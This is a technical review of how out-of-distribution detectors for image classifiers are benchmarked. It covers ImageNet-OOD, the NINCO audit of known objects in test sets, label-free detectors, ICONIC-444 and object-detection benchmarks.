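Removing relatives and organisms left 5,074 candidate classes to check by hand. Comparing each with all 1,000 known classes would have taken more than five million comparisons, so Yang and colleagues kept only the 2,874 candidates that share a direct parent with a known class. For "microwave", these include "oven", "hot plate" and "coffee maker". They then compared example images for 13,831 pairs and picked 1,000 classes that a person could tell apart from the known classes with the same parent. "Viola" fails such a test because it looks almost the same as "violin".

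They applied the granularity rule to these 1,000 classes, then inspected the 1,000 remaining images closest to ImageNet's validation images in the features of a ResNet-50. They removed "Aqualung" at this stage because nearly all its pictures show a scuba diver, which is a known class. The two names are far apart in WordNet, so comparing only close relatives had missed the overlap. The final set has 31,807 images in 637 classes, including fried eggs and capacitors. Selecting the classes took 20 hours, and the last review took six. If the 20 hours covered all 13,831 comparisons, each took about five seconds.

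Rozumnyi and colleagues object that ImageNet-OOD was still not produced by exactly the same process as ImageNet-1K, which could leave a covariate shift. Yang and colleagues' own experiment with untrained networks offers some evidence against a large shift.

### Restyled known classes against new ones

Yang and colleagues first asked whether detectors respond more strongly to a new class or to an unfamiliar look when both are equally far from the training images. They split ImageNet-OOD and the renditions in ImageNet-R into 100 subsets each, grouping images by their distance from the nearest ImageNet-1K image. They measured this distance with a separate network trained without labels on PASS, a dataset independent of ImageNet, and computed the detection scores with a ResNet-50 classifier.

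Images farther from ImageNet were easier to detect in both sets, but at similar distances, energy, ViM and ReAct detected the restyled known classes more easily than the new ones. Yang and colleagues fitted a straight line of AUROC against distance to each set. For energy, the 95% confidence interval for the intercept, the line's AUROC at distance zero, was 85.0% to 87.4% on ImageNet-R and 75.5% to 77.9% on ImageNet-OOD. The two intervals did not overlap for ViM or ReAct either, but they did for MSP. The intercepts summarize the gap fairly only if the two lines have similar slopes. The result also depends on the single network used to measure distance.

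Yang and colleagues illustrated the same sensitivity with a single photograph of an ostrich. The classifier recognised it with nearly 100% confidence, and all four detectors scored it above 99% of ImageNet-OOD. On a zoomed-in version, the classifier was still right, with 98% confidence, and MSP still scored the image above 95.3% of ImageNet-OOD. Energy scored it above only 83.7%, ViM above 61.6% and ReAct above 61.4%.

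In a more systematic experiment, Yang and colleagues gave five ResNet-50 networks random weights and ran seven detectors on them. An untrained network has learnt no classes, so a detector of new classes should score 50%. The detectors scored about 50% on ImageNet-OOD, but they flagged severely blurred ImageNet-C images as OOD and rated severely noisy images, and often ImageNet-R images, as more in-distribution than ordinary photographs. This is probably because blur removes the fine detail that even random filters respond to, while noise adds more of it. Two other architectures gave similar results, except for ViM on one of them.

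The scores near 50% on ImageNet-OOD suggest that its images do not differ from ImageNet's in such simple properties. The blur result shows that a detector can separate two sets of images without using any information about classes. The noise result suggests that trained networks do not work the same way, since training normally makes noisy images look less familiar rather than more.

### Results over 13 networks

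In their main comparison, Yang and colleagues tested nine detectors, from MSP (2017) to Max-Cosine (2023), which compares the direction of the feature vector with each class's weights. They averaged each detector's AUROC over 13 convolutional networks trained on ImageNet-1K. In the first two columns of results, the known-class images are ordinary ImageNet photographs. In the other three, the known-class images are all altered or restyled, and the new classes come from ImageNet-OOD.

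| Detector | ImageNet against OpenImage-O | ImageNet against ImageNet-OOD | ImageNet-C as known side | ImageNet-R as known side | ImageNet-Sketch as known side |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 84.6 | 79.8 | 55.5 | 48.0 | 46.4 |
| Max-logit | 87.9 | 80.5 | 52.3 | 40.4 | 41.0 |
| Energy | 87.6 | 79.9 | 51.5 | 38.9 | 39.9 |
| Max-Cosine | 85.8 | 80.7 | 55.4 | 36.3 | 38.0 |
| ViM | 88.9 | 79.8 | 46.4 | 35.9 | 31.8 |
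| ASH-B | 90.1 | 79.5 | 51.5 | 46.2 | 41.8 |
| ReAct | 82.7 | 63.4 | 41.4 | 35.0 | 36.9 |
| Mahalanobis | 76.0 | 64.8 | 43.6 | 37.8 | 30.7 |
| KNN | 76.0 | 59.3 | 39.7 | 36.9 | 26.3 |

On OpenImage-O, ASH-B beats MSP by 5.5 points and ViM beats it by 4.3. On ImageNet-OOD, ASH-B is 0.3 points behind MSP and ViM is level with it. The largest gain among these methods on ImageNet-OOD is Max-Cosine's 0.9 points. Yang and colleagues also tested three other methods on a ResNet-50. ODIN, which rescales the logits before the softmax, beat MSP by 3.4 points on OpenImage-O and 1.2 on ImageNet-OOD. OpenMax, which estimates a probability for an unknown class, beat it by 3.4 and 1.0. GradNorm, which computes its score from the network's gradients, did worse than MSP by 3.6 points on OpenImage-O and 5.4 on ImageNet-OOD.

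Yang and colleagues attribute the loss of these gains to the removal of covariate shift. This is plausible, but the two test sets differ in how their classes were chosen as well as in their source. Nearly all of ImageNet-OOD's classes are close relatives of known classes, whereas OpenImage-O's were not chosen for that closeness. A detector might lose its advantage because the new classes are similar to known ones, as ovens are to microwaves, even if the photographs in the two sets looked alike.

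The columns with altered images do not have this problem, because the new classes stay the same and only the known side changes. With ImageNet-R or ImageNet-Sketch as the known side, every detector has an AUROC below 50%, though MSP's is the highest. This means a drawing of a known class is more likely than not to receive a lower score than a photograph of a new one. By the pooling rule, a known side of equal parts ImageNet and ImageNet-R would give MSP an AUROC of 63.9% and ViM 57.9%, although the two tie on ordinary photographs.

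Yang and colleagues also measured what share of correctly classified images a detector discards when its threshold rejects 75% of ImageNet-OOD. On ordinary photographs, MSP discarded 18% and ViM 22%. On ImageNet-C the figures were 54% and 85%, and on ImageNet-R they were 42% and 69%. Max-logit was no worse than MSP on ordinary photographs, but it discarded 66% of the correctly classified ImageNet-C images.

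### Why max-logit gains on one task and loses on another

In failure detection, a detector should accept an image only if the classifier labels it correctly, so it should reject misclassified images of known classes as well as images of new classes. Yang and colleagues found that MSP beat all eight other detectors on this task with every pair of datasets they used. With ImageNet and ImageNet-OOD, MSP scored 86.9% and max-logit 84.1%, but max-logit was 0.7 points better than MSP at detecting new classes on the same images.

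To find out why, Yang and colleagues split the known images by whether the classifier was right.

| AUROC | MSP | Max-logit |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly classified known images against new classes | 86.9 | 86.3 |
| Misclassified known images against new classes | 54.7 | 61.8 |
| Correctly classified against misclassified known images | 86.4 | 77.7 |

The pooling rule weights the first two rows by the shares of correctly classified and misclassified images. With an accuracy of 76%, about that of a ResNet-50, the pooled figures are 79.2% for MSP and 80.4% for max-logit. Relative to MSP, max-logit's pooled figure loses about half a point from correctly classified images and gains 1.7 points from misclassified ones. In failure detection, the detector should reject the roughly 12,000 misclassified validation images as well as the 31,807 new-class images. The same arithmetic then gives 86.8% for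 MSP and 83.9% for max-logit.

So max-logit improves on MSP by giving higher scores to known images that the classifier gets wrong, not by finding more new classes. Suppose, for example, that a classifier of three dog breeds sees a photograph of a malamute and produces logits of 12.1 for "husky", 12 for "malamute" and 2 for "beagle". The classifier is wrong and its top probability is only about 52%, but its largest logit is high. A fox with logits of 8, 5 and 2 has a top probability of 95% but a lower largest logit. Max-logit ranks the malamute above the fox, which is right for detecting new classes, while MSP ranks the fox higher. For failure detection, both images are errors, and MSP at least gives the malamute a low score.

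### Grading both shifts instead of drawing a line

Long, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, reach a more favourable conclusion about detectors. They compare deciding what counts as a new class to the old puzzle of how many grains make a heap. For example, ImageNet-21K treats "African bush elephant" and "African elephant" as separate classes. They kept such cases and graded the images of ImageNet-21K on two eight-level scales, one for distance in content from ImageNet-1K and one for distance in appearance. To measure these distances, they split the features of CLIP, a network trained to match web images with their captions, into content and style parts.

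With a ResNet-50, most detectors gained nearly 40 points of AUROC between the lowest and highest levels of content. The average gain per level was 5.6 points for MSP and ASH and 6.6 for KNN. The AUROC of GradNorm and RankFeat hardly changed with content. A change of appearance had a smaller and opposite effect, lowering MSP's AUROC by about 2 points per level.

Long and colleagues then generated images in much stronger styles, such as paper cut-outs. Many detectors now flagged images more easily as the style became more extreme. This fits with Yang and colleagues' results. ImageNet-21K consists mostly of photographs like those in ImageNet-1K, so a detector has little to react to except content, whereas the drawings in ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch are a much bigger change. However, the comparison between 5.6 and 2 points is only rough, because levels of content and levels of style aren't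 measured on a common scale.

### Detectors that never see the labels

Some detectors use no class labels. Their networks learn from a substitute task, such as recognising when two crops come from the same photograph, and the detectors flag images whose features are far from those of the training set. These detectors often do well when the new classes come from another dataset. Yang, Yu and Desell (2025), in *Can We Ignore Labels in Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, argue that this success can depend on how the test sets were built.

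Their theorem applies to a network that keeps only the information its substitute task requires. Suppose an image $x$ consists of two statistically independent parts, $x_1$ and $x_2$. The substitute task depends only on $x_1$, and the class label $y$ only on $x_2$. The most compact features $z$ that suffice for the task then contain nothing about $x_2$, and therefore nothing about the class:

$$I(x_2; z) = 0 \quad \text{and} \quad I(y; z) = 0,$$

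where $I$ is mutual information, the amount that one variable reveals about another. No detector that uses these features can tell trained classes from new ones. Training only on images of certain classes does not help, because choosing images by $x_2$ reveals nothing about $x_1$. Yang, Yu and Desell call this label blindness. A network that learns to tell faces apart, for example, might ignore their expressions, and then it could not notice a new expression.

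Full independence is rare in real photographs, and real networks do not compress perfectly. Yang, Yu and Desell therefore use Fano's inequality, a standard bound, to argue that errors must remain frequent when features contain only a little information about the class. Experiments are needed to find how little information is too little.

In the Adjacent OOD detection test, a random quarter of a single dataset's classes serve as the new classes, and training uses the rest. Known and new images come from the same source, so a detector cannot succeed by recognising which dataset an image came from. Each test was repeated with three random splits.

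| AUROC | Facial expressions | Car models | Food |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP, trained with labels | 70.8 | 69.2 | 78.8 |
| SimCLR features with KNN | 52.0 | 52.5 | 61.1 |
| SimCLR features with Mahalanobis distance | 55.0 | 52.7 | 64.4 |
| Rotation-trained features with KNN | 46.1 | 51.1 | 49.7 |
| Diffusion model, perceptual distance | 54.7 | 53.8 | 52.9 |
| CLIPN, best of three scores | 58.7 | 81.1 | 84.9 |

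SimCLR learns by matching crops, the rotation-trained network learns partly by recognising how far an image has been rotated, and the diffusion model learns by filling in hidden parts of an image. All three were close to chance on faces and cars, though SimCLR did somewhat better on food. MSP was clearly better than all three but still poor, with an FPR95 above 80% on every dataset.

CLIPN, a detector based on CLIP, did not train on the labels of these datasets, but its pretraining data included many captions that name cars and dishes. It beat MSP on both cars and dishes. The captions were less useful for expressions, because some pictures captioned "angry" show a fist and no face. The theorem does not cover this kind of pretraining.

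The failure is not universal, since SimCLR did reasonably well on random splits of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two collections of tiny images whose classes look more different from one another. Yang, Yu and Desell accept that detectors that don't use labels are useful where closely overlapping new classes are unlikely. But the experiments show that a detector's good score against another dataset is weak evidence that it can find new classes within its own dataset.

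### Later detectors on ImageNet-OOD

Newer systems score much higher on ImageNet-OOD than the roughly 80% that Yang and colleagues reported, but better detectors account for only part of the gain. Rozumnyi and colleagues tested 21 detectors, including several from 2024 and 2025, on eight classifiers. With the best detector for each classifier, AUROC on ImageNet-OOD ranged from 85.6% for a ResNet-50 to 96.2% for EVA02-L, a large vision transformer. Every classifier did better on OpenImage-O, where the range was 91.9% to 98.8%.

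EVA02-L and four other classifiers were trained on ImageNet-21K with its labels before they were trained on ImageNet-1K. ImageNet-OOD is drawn from ImageNet-21K, so these networks had already learnt its "new" classes, very probably from the same images. They may still be good detectors in practice, but their scores do not show how a system handles a class absent from its training data. DINOv2 and DINOv3, which were trained without labels on other large collections, reached 91.5% and 90.0%.

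The ResNet-50 was trained only on ImageNet-1K, so its 85.6% is the fairest figure to compare with the older results. It is about six points higher than the 79.2% that Yang and colleagues found for MSP on a ResNet-50. Better detectors do not explain the whole gain, since Rozumnyi and colleagues used a cleaned set of known images and picked the best of 21 detectors after seeing the results.

Detectors based on CLIP can also improve greatly on some test sets of new classes but not on others. They compare an image with the names of the known classes, and the basic version, MCM, applies a softmax to the similarities, much as MSP does with logits. NegLabel, from 2024, adds thousands of words that name other things and flags an image that matches those words better than the class names. Across eight models, using a list of such words from WordNet lowered the average FPR95 from 41.8% to 1.2% on iNaturalist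 and from 44.9% to 29.6% on OpenImage-O. On ImageNet-OOD, it rose slightly, from 65.7% to 66.3%.

In this case the reason is more about meaning than appearance. NegLabel picks words far from every known class, so its list is unlikely to include close relatives of a known class. When Rozumnyi and colleagues instead had GPT-5.4 list close relatives for each known class, FPR95 on ImageNet-OOD fell to 55.5%. Using the true names of ImageNet-OOD's classes lowered it to 17.0%, though no one would have those names in practice.

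At least one recent gain carries over to ImageNet-OOD. *Component-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Liu, Chang and colleagues, 2026) presents CoOD, which uses a language model to list the visible parts of each known class and then checks an image for those parts and their arrangement. Its average AUROC on SUN, Places, iNaturalist and Textures was 96.2%, six points above MCM. On ImageNet-OOD its AUROC was 84.6%, also about six points above MCM, and FPR95 fell from 81.0% to 51.4%. CoOD is much slower, though, processing about 1.5 images per second on hardware that runs MCM at 89.

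## Known objects hidden in new-class test sets: what NINCO found and fixed

A test set of new classes should contain no objects from the known classes. Bitterwolf and colleagues checked the test sets commonly used with ImageNet-1K and found known objects in every one. In three sets, more than half of the images contained one. Following the usual practice in the field, they count an image as OOD only if no ImageNet-1K object appears anywhere in it, including the background. If one does appear, a detector that recognises it and accepts the image is penalised for a correct decision.

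### Categorical and incidental contamination

Categorical contamination occurs when a whole class in the OOD set coincides with a known class or is a variety of one. For example, the Places class "hayfield" overlaps with the ImageNet-1K class "hay". The "underwater" pictures in Places mostly show coral reefs or scuba divers, which are both ImageNet-1K classes. Species, a set of photographs from the nature-observation site iNaturalist, has the same problem on a larger scale. Its biggest group, fungi, largely coincides with the ImageNet-1K class "mushroom".

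Incidental contamination occurs when a photograph of a new class also contains a known object. A picture labelled "sky" may have a plane in it, and a table knife often lies next to a plate. In Textures, the stripes in the class "striped" often belong to a zebra.

Deleting overlapping classes removes categorical contamination, but finding incidental contamination requires inspecting each image. The researchers who introduced ViM deleted the classes "bubbly", "honeycombed", "cobwebbed" and "spiralled" from Textures because they matched known classes. According to Bitterwolf and colleagues' count, this lowered the share of contaminated images only from 25.6% to 20.0%.

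Class names are also a poor guide to categorical contamination, particularly in sets taken from ImageNet-21K. In WordNet's tree, "police dog" is neither above nor below any other dog class, yet most of its pictures show German shepherds, which are a known class. SSB-hard and SSB-easy come from a benchmark that treats "rainbow lorikeet" as new although "lorikeet" is a known class. ImageNet-O likewise treats "analytical balance" as new although "scale" is known.

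### The audit

Bitterwolf and colleagues looked for known objects in about 400 random images from each test set. They left out unclear cases, which made up at most 6.7% of any sample. At this sample size, an estimated share near 50% is uncertain by about five percentage points either way.

A perfect detector ranks every truly new image below every image with a known object. If a share $p$ of the OOD set contains known objects and these images score like ordinary ID images, the mixture rule gives this detector an FPR95 of $0.95p$ and an AUROC of $1 - p/2$. The last two columns apply these formulas to the shares from the audit.

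| Test set | Images with a known object | FPR95 of a perfect detector | AUROC of a perfect detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places | 59.5% | 56.5% | 70.3% |
| Species | 57.0% | 54.2% | 71.5% |
| SSB-easy | 53.4% | 50.7% | 73.3% |
| SSB-hard | 41.6% | 39.5% | 79.2% |
| Textures | 25.6% | 24.3% | 87.2% |
| ImageNet-O | 20.2% | 19.2% | 89.9% |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9% | 4.7% | 97.6% |
| iNaturalist plants | 2.5% | 2.4% | 98.8% |

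These limits affect how to interpret published scores. Rozumnyi and colleagues' best FPR95 on Places with a ResNet-50 is 64.9%, only about eight points above the limit of 56.5%. It would be a terrible result if a perfect detector could score zero.

Few images in OpenImage-O and the iNaturalist plant set contain known objects. People had checked the OpenImage-O images for such objects, and close-up photographs of plants presumably leave little room for anything else.

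### How a better detector can get a worse score

Bitterwolf and colleagues argue that contamination hurts good detectors more than weak ones. They illustrate this with a vision transformer and a weaker ResNet-50, which both use MSP and accept an image when its top probability is at least 38%. In a photograph of an empty desert road, the transformer recognises a roadside pole, which is an ImageNet-1K class, and accepts the image. The ResNet-50 recognises nothing and rejects it. In a photograph of a flying fox with oranges behind it, the transformer recognises the oranges and accepts the image. The ResNet-50 classifies the animal as a squirrel monkey, but with so little confidence that it rejects the image. The benchmark counts both of the transformer's acceptances as errors and both of the ResNet-50's rejections as correct.

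A large enough share of such images can reverse a ranking. Suppose half of a test set contains known objects. A strong detector accepts 20% of the truly new images and 90% of the images with known objects, so its reported FPR95 is

$$0.5 \times 20\% + 0.5 \times 90\% = 55\%.$$

A weak detector accepts 35% of the new images and only 60% of those with known objects. Its reported figure is

$$0.5 \times 35\% + 0.5 \times 60\% = 47.5\%.$$

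The weak detector looks better by 7.5 points, although it accepts 15 points more of the new-class images it should reject. With these acceptance rates, it ranks higher whenever contamination exceeds one third. Both detectors are set to accept 95% of ordinary known images, so they can differ this much on the known objects in the test set only if those objects are harder to recognise than usual, for example because they are small or half-hidden.

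It is debatable whether a detector should accept the flying fox picture. The classifier will label it "orange", which correctly names something in the picture but is useless to anyone asking about the animal. A single score for the whole image cannot show that it contains both a known object and an unknown one. Bitterwolf and colleagues treat acceptance as correct, but they avoid the dispute in their own test set by leaving such pictures out.

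### Scores before and after cleaning

To measure the effect, Bitterwolf and colleagues evaluated detectors on the audited samples twice, once with all the images and once without the contaminated and unclear ones. The FPR95 figures below are for a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet-21K.

| | Species, full | Species, cleaned | Places, full | Places, cleaned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 66.2% | 40.7% | 59.5% | 39.9% |
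| Mahalanobis distance | 49.5% | 16.3% | 58.3% | 32.0% |

On Species, MSP improves by 25.6 points and Mahalanobis distance by 33.2. On Places, the gains are 19.6 and 26.3 points. Mahalanobis distance was ahead both with and without the contamination, so the ranking did not change, but contamination reduced its lead on Places from 7.9 points to 1.2.

The same figures can be used to estimate how often the detectors accepted the images that cleaning removed. In Species, 57% of the sample contained known objects, and solving the mixture rule for the acceptance rate of these images gives about 85% for MSP and 75% for Mahalanobis distance. In Places, the rates are roughly 72% and 75%. All four are well below the 95% rate for ordinary ImageNet photographs, so the limits in the audit table are somewhat too pessimistic. A perfect detector that accepted 75% of the contaminated images in Places would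 have an FPR95 of about 45% rather than 56.5%.

On Species, the better detector also accepted fewer of the images with known objects, the opposite of the pattern in the worked example. But this compares two scores on one network. Bitterwolf and colleagues' argument about the pole and the oranges concerns a stronger network against a weaker one, where the danger is probably greater.

Detector rankings changed between the older sets and NINCO. With a larger-input version of the transformer, ViM was the best detector on the older sets and relative Mahalanobis distance came sixth. On NINCO, Mahalanobis distance came first and relative Mahalanobis distance second. The ranking on cleaned samples of the older sets was in between, with ViM and Mahalanobis distance tied for first at an average FPR95 of 22.4% and relative Mahalanobis distance third. So contamination seems to explain part of the change,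 and NINCO's choice of classes the rest.

### Building NINCO

Bitterwolf and colleagues inspected every image in NINCO (No ImageNet Class Objects) themselves instead of hiring crowd workers or students. An automatic filter could not have produced a clean and difficult test set, because it would have to be good at the task the set is meant to test.

The researchers who built NINCO began by choosing classes and checking the definition of each against WordNet, Wikipedia and iNaturalist's species pages. An ImageNet class often has several keywords that differ slightly in meaning, and a candidate had to fall outside all of them. For example, the class "orangutan" also has the keyword *Pongo pygmaeus*, which refers only to the Bornean species. A Sumatran orangutan belongs to a different species but is still an orangutan, so it cannot count as new. A northern elephant seal can count as new because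 it lacks the external ears of a sea lion, the known class it most resembles.

They then went through the images of each class. Because 1,000 classes are too many to remember, the screen showed the five ImageNet-1K classes that a vision transformer ranked most likely for each image. They removed an image if a known object was even partly visible or if they were in doubt. They also removed images that didn't show the new class itself, such as iNaturalist's many photographs of animal tracks and remains.

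The memory aid could introduce a bias, because people are more likely to overlook a known object when the transformer has missed it too. Any errors left in NINCO would then tend to be objects that 2023 networks failed to recognise, and these errors would lower the scores of later networks that do recognise the objects.

The finished set has 5,879 images in 64 classes. Of these classes, 35 came from Species and seven from Food-101, a collection of photographs of dishes. Four came from Caltech-101, four from a collection of objects in nursing homes and three from Places. Only one, "bagpipe", came from ImageNet-21K, and the remaining ten came from iNaturalist, Flickr and other websites. Most classes have about 100 images, though the smallest has 31 and the largest 176.

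Bitterwolf and colleagues also released the 2,715 images that remained after they cleaned samples from 11 older test sets. They recommend that anyone who reports results on one of those sets also report results on its cleaned sample, so that readers can see whether contamination affects the conclusion.

### Results class by class

NINCO's main measure is the FPR95 for each class, averaged over the 64 classes with equal weight. Bitterwolf and colleagues ask researchers to publish the per-class figures too, because detectors with similar averages can fail on different classes. The table gives some of these figures for a vision transformer (ViT) and a ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, both pretrained on ImageNet-21K.

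| FPR95 | ViT, MSP | ViT, Mahalanobis | ConvNeXt, MSP | ConvNeXt, Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Galápagos fur seal | 100% | 97.8% | 98.9% | 100% |
| Donuts | 81.0% | 84.0% | 76.0% | 77.0% |
| High heels | 46.5% | 79.8% | 41.4% | 48.5% |
| Windsor chair | 97.2% | 15.5% | 81.7% | 97.2% |
| Long-tailed silverfish | 59.0% | 8.0% | 35.0% | 92.0% |
| Gramophone | 7.1% | 0% | 0% | 87.5% |
| Average of all 64 classes | 51.9% | 27.5% | 47.2% | 49.6% |

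The Galápagos fur seal is the hardest class for the best detector, the ViT with Mahalanobis distance. The networks usually classify it as a sea lion. The next hardest is the cat-faced spider, which the networks confuse with the barn spider. The detector accepts 91% of these spiders as known classes. Most people would probably make both mistakes, but they would not confuse a donut with a bagel or a chicken quesadilla with a burrito. The detector accepts 84% of the donuts and 73% of the quesadillas.

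The photographs contain enough information to tell fur seals from sea lions. A vision transformer trained on all the ImageNet-21K classes, including "fur seal", labelled 92% of the fur seal photographs correctly and only 6% as sea lions. But that network learnt from labelled examples of fur seals, which a detector of new classes doesn't have.

Some odd failures don't show up in the averages. Mahalanobis distance nearly halves MSP's average on the ViT but does much worse than MSP on high heels. On the ConvNeXt, the two methods have similar averages (47.2% and 49.6%), but Mahalanobis distance accepts 87.5% of gramophones, while MSP rejects all of them.

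Max-logit has a lower average than MSP on the ViT, at 37.8%, but mainly because it does better on the easier classes. On the hard classes it is about as bad as MSP, so a reader who saw only the average would wrongly conclude that max-logit is better in general.

Bitterwolf and colleagues tested 26 classifiers in this way. Relative Mahalanobis distance beat MSP on 22 of them, while plain Mahalanobis distance, which produced the best single result, beat it on only 15. The cosine scores, which compare the direction of an image's feature vector with the average direction of each class, were also fairly consistent. For the 12 networks trained only on ImageNet-1K, the best average FPR95 ranged from 53.7% to 64.1%, although their classification accuracy ranged from 77.7% to 85.1%. All of these networks still accept more than half of the new images, so contamination cannot be the main reason they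 do badly.

### Plain black images and other unit tests

Bitterwolf and colleagues also provide 17 synthetic tests of 400 images each. The images are single colours, stripes, several sorts of noise, blobs, or ImageNet photographs with shuffled pixels. Any decent detector should reject all of them. Bitterwolf and colleagues therefore suggest leaving these images out of the average and counting the tests on which FPR95 exceeds 10%, because good results on other images could hide a total failure on one sort.

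Many detectors that do well on photographs fail on simple synthetic images. With the pretrained ViT, ViM has an average FPR95 of 32.6% on NINCO, far better than MSP, but it accepts every plain white image and 46% of the grey ones. On the pretrained ConvNeXt, ViM and Mahalanobis distance both accept every black, white and grey image, while MSP rejects them all. ViM, Mahalanobis distance and relative Mahalanobis distance each fail several tests on at least 21 of the 26 classifiers, compared with only seven for the cosine scores.

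The best detector on NINCO, the ViT with Mahalanobis distance, passes all 17 tests, so a detector can do well on both photographs and blank images, though success on one doesn't guarantee success on the other. A covered lens or a broken camera can produce a black frame, which a system could catch with a simple check of the pixel values. But a detector that fails on such images may also fail on others that are harder to guess, which would be more worrying.

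### The ceiling on OpenOOD's near-OOD score

OpenOOD's near-OOD score for ImageNet-1K is now the average of the AUROCs on SSB-hard and NINCO. SSB-hard is still contaminated with known objects. If those objects score like ordinary ID images, a perfect detector gets 79.2% on SSB-hard and 100% on NINCO, so its near-OOD score is 89.6%.

Contamination also makes improvements look smaller. Under the same assumption, a detector that improved by 10 points at separating truly new images from known ones would gain only 5.8 points on SSB-hard. If it gained the full 10 points on NINCO, its near-OOD score would rise by 7.9 points.

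Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) report in *ICONIC-444* that near-OOD AUROCs on ImageNet benchmarks range from 51.0% to 81.4%, and they also note that contamination lowers these figures. The top of that range is 18.6 points below 100% but only about eight below the ceiling. Scores can be higher on a clean set such as NINCO, where Bitterwolf and colleagues (2023) measured an AUROC of 95.0% for the pretrained ViT with Mahalanobis distance and at best 85.5% for a ResNet-50.

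The acceptance rates on Species and Places suggest that contaminated images score somewhat lower than ordinary ID images. If an ordinary ID image outranked a contaminated one 65% of the time instead of the assumed 50%, the ceiling would be 85.4% on SSB-hard and 92.7% on the average. The calculation also assumes that OpenOOD's copy of SSB-hard has the same contamination rate as the 400 audited images.

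A detector can exceed the ceiling only by giving known objects in SSB-hard lower scores than known objects in ImageNet, which it could do by reacting to clutter, small objects or unusual framing. Its measured performance on SSB-hard would then improve because it rejects known objects that it should recognise.

### What NINCO leaves unsolved

Bitterwolf and colleagues chose NINCO's classes by hand, aiming for variety and difficulty. They had little alternative, because nobody can randomly sample everything that might appear in a photo. The average FPR95 of 27.5% therefore applies only to these 64 classes, and a different mix would have produced a different number.

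NINCO is also small, as Krumpl and colleagues note. In a class of 100 images with a true FPR95 of 50%, chance can move the measured figure by about ten points in either direction. In the class of 31 images, a single image changes the figure by more than three points. The per-class results are good for spotting large failures, such as the one on gramophones, but not for choosing between two similar detectors.

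Nearly all of NINCO's images come from outside ImageNet, so a detector may respond to the look of a nursing home or an iNaturalist photograph rather than to the new class. ImageNet-OOD avoids most of this problem, but not every image in it was inspected, so it probably contains more incidental contamination. A gain on both sets is therefore more convincing than a gain on only one. Most of NINCO's classes also appear in ImageNet-21K, so they may not be new to a network pretrained on that dataset.

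Researchers have continued to use contaminated test sets since the audit. In *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Liang, Hou and colleagues (2025) present LogitGap, a score based on the average gap between the largest logit and the others. They test it on NINCO, ImageNet-OOD and ImageNet-O and describe the categories in all three as disjoint from the known ones, but the audit found an ImageNet-1K object in about a fifth of ImageNet-O's images. That share would be smaller in their experiments with only 100 known ImageNet classes, since fewer objects would count as known.

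### Preventing contamination at the source

ICONIC-444 avoids contamination by controlling how the photographs are taken. Krumpl and colleagues used a prototype of an industrial sorting machine, in which small objects slide down a chute and fall past a camera in front of a blue light. Software then cuts out each object, so each picture shows only that object on a plain background. They ran one class at a time and cleaned the machine between classes. The dataset has more than 3.1 million images of 444 classes, 387 of them food, such as wheat varieties, beans and nuts. The other 57 include glass, stones and coins.

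People who had not worked on the dataset estimated the remaining error by looking at 144 images from each class, 63,936 in all. They found 25 unexpected objects (about 0.04%), mostly natural debris such as bits of fruit skin. But nobody can tell 12 varieties of wheat apart by eye, so the purity of those classes depends on the seed suppliers.

Krumpl and colleagues define four classification tasks, each with between 7 and 324 foods as the known classes. Other foods serve as near-OOD and non-food objects as far-OOD. An "extreme" group adds photographs from ImageNet, iNaturalist, Places and Textures. They ran 22 post-hoc detectors on two small networks. The table shows the average FPR95 over the four tasks for six of the detectors, including GRAM, which checks how activations in several layers vary together.

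| Detector | Near-OOD: other foods | Far-OOD: non-food objects | Extreme: unrelated photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 35.7% | 19.8% | 0.0% |
| KNN | 43.8% | 33.6% | 18.9% |
| ViM | 45.4% | 32.4% | 15.9% |
| Energy | 59.8% | 48.6% | 55.5% |
| MSP | 68.8% | 60.7% | 57.2% |
| ASH-B | 86.5% | 80.5% | 82.3% |

The near-OOD and far-OOD sets contain almost no known objects, so these error rates reflect real mistakes. On the task with seven kinds of almond, even GRAM accepted 90.6% of wood pellets and 57.6% of cigarette butts. Krumpl and colleagues also report the false positive rate at a threshold that accepts 99% of known images, because a food company can hardly afford to throw away 5% of its good product. At that threshold, GRAM's near-OOD false positive rate rises from 35.7% to 54.6%.

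ICONIC-444 still contains appearance cues. Krumpl and colleagues set the lighting and camera for food, so glass and other non-food objects can come out overexposed or full of reflections. They consider this realistic because a food-sorting machine would photograph a shard of glass in the same way, but a detector can therefore reject some far-OOD images because of the glare. This affects the near-OOD comparison between foods less. To check whether backgrounds revealed the class, they covered the almonds in the pictures and trained a network on the backgrounds alone, and it did no better than guessing.

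The extreme group may repeat, on a tiny scale, the old mistake of including known objects. ImageNet-1K and ICONIC-444 both have a class called "acorn". If acorns are among the known foods in the largest task, ImageNet's acorn photographs are categorical contamination by Bitterwolf and colleagues' definition.

The dataset covers a narrow domain. Feature-based detectors such as KNN and ViM do well on it, which Krumpl and colleagues attribute to how uniform the pictures are. They also find that the detectors rank differently on ImageNet. The results are therefore useful for checking whether detectors fail even when the test set is uncontaminated, but not for choosing a detector for ordinary photographs.

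### The same fault in object detection

An object detector draws a box around each object it finds and assigns the box a class. Researchers have adapted OOD detection to this task by scoring every box. Their standard benchmark takes its known classes from Pascal VOC, which has 20 everyday categories, or from BDD100K, which contains driving scenes. The OOD images come from two larger collections, COCO and Open Images.

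The benchmark assumes that no known object appears in any OOD image, so it counts every predicted box in those images as a mistake. *FindMeIfYouCan* (Montoya, Gomez-Villa and colleagues, 2025) shows that this is false. The OOD images contain people, whole or in part, and "person" is a known class. They also contain dining tables, another known class, because the original labels cover only the spoons, glasses and food on the tables. When a model correctly finds a person in the background, the benchmark therefore counts the box as a mistake, even though its OOD score should ideally be low.

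Montoya and colleagues first automatically removed images whose labels named a known class, then checked the rest by hand for unlabelled people and tables. For Pascal VOC, they also added new images and sorted them into a near group, such as foxes and laptops, and a far group of objects unlike any known class. The cleaned benchmark has six sets of 908 to 1,873 images each.

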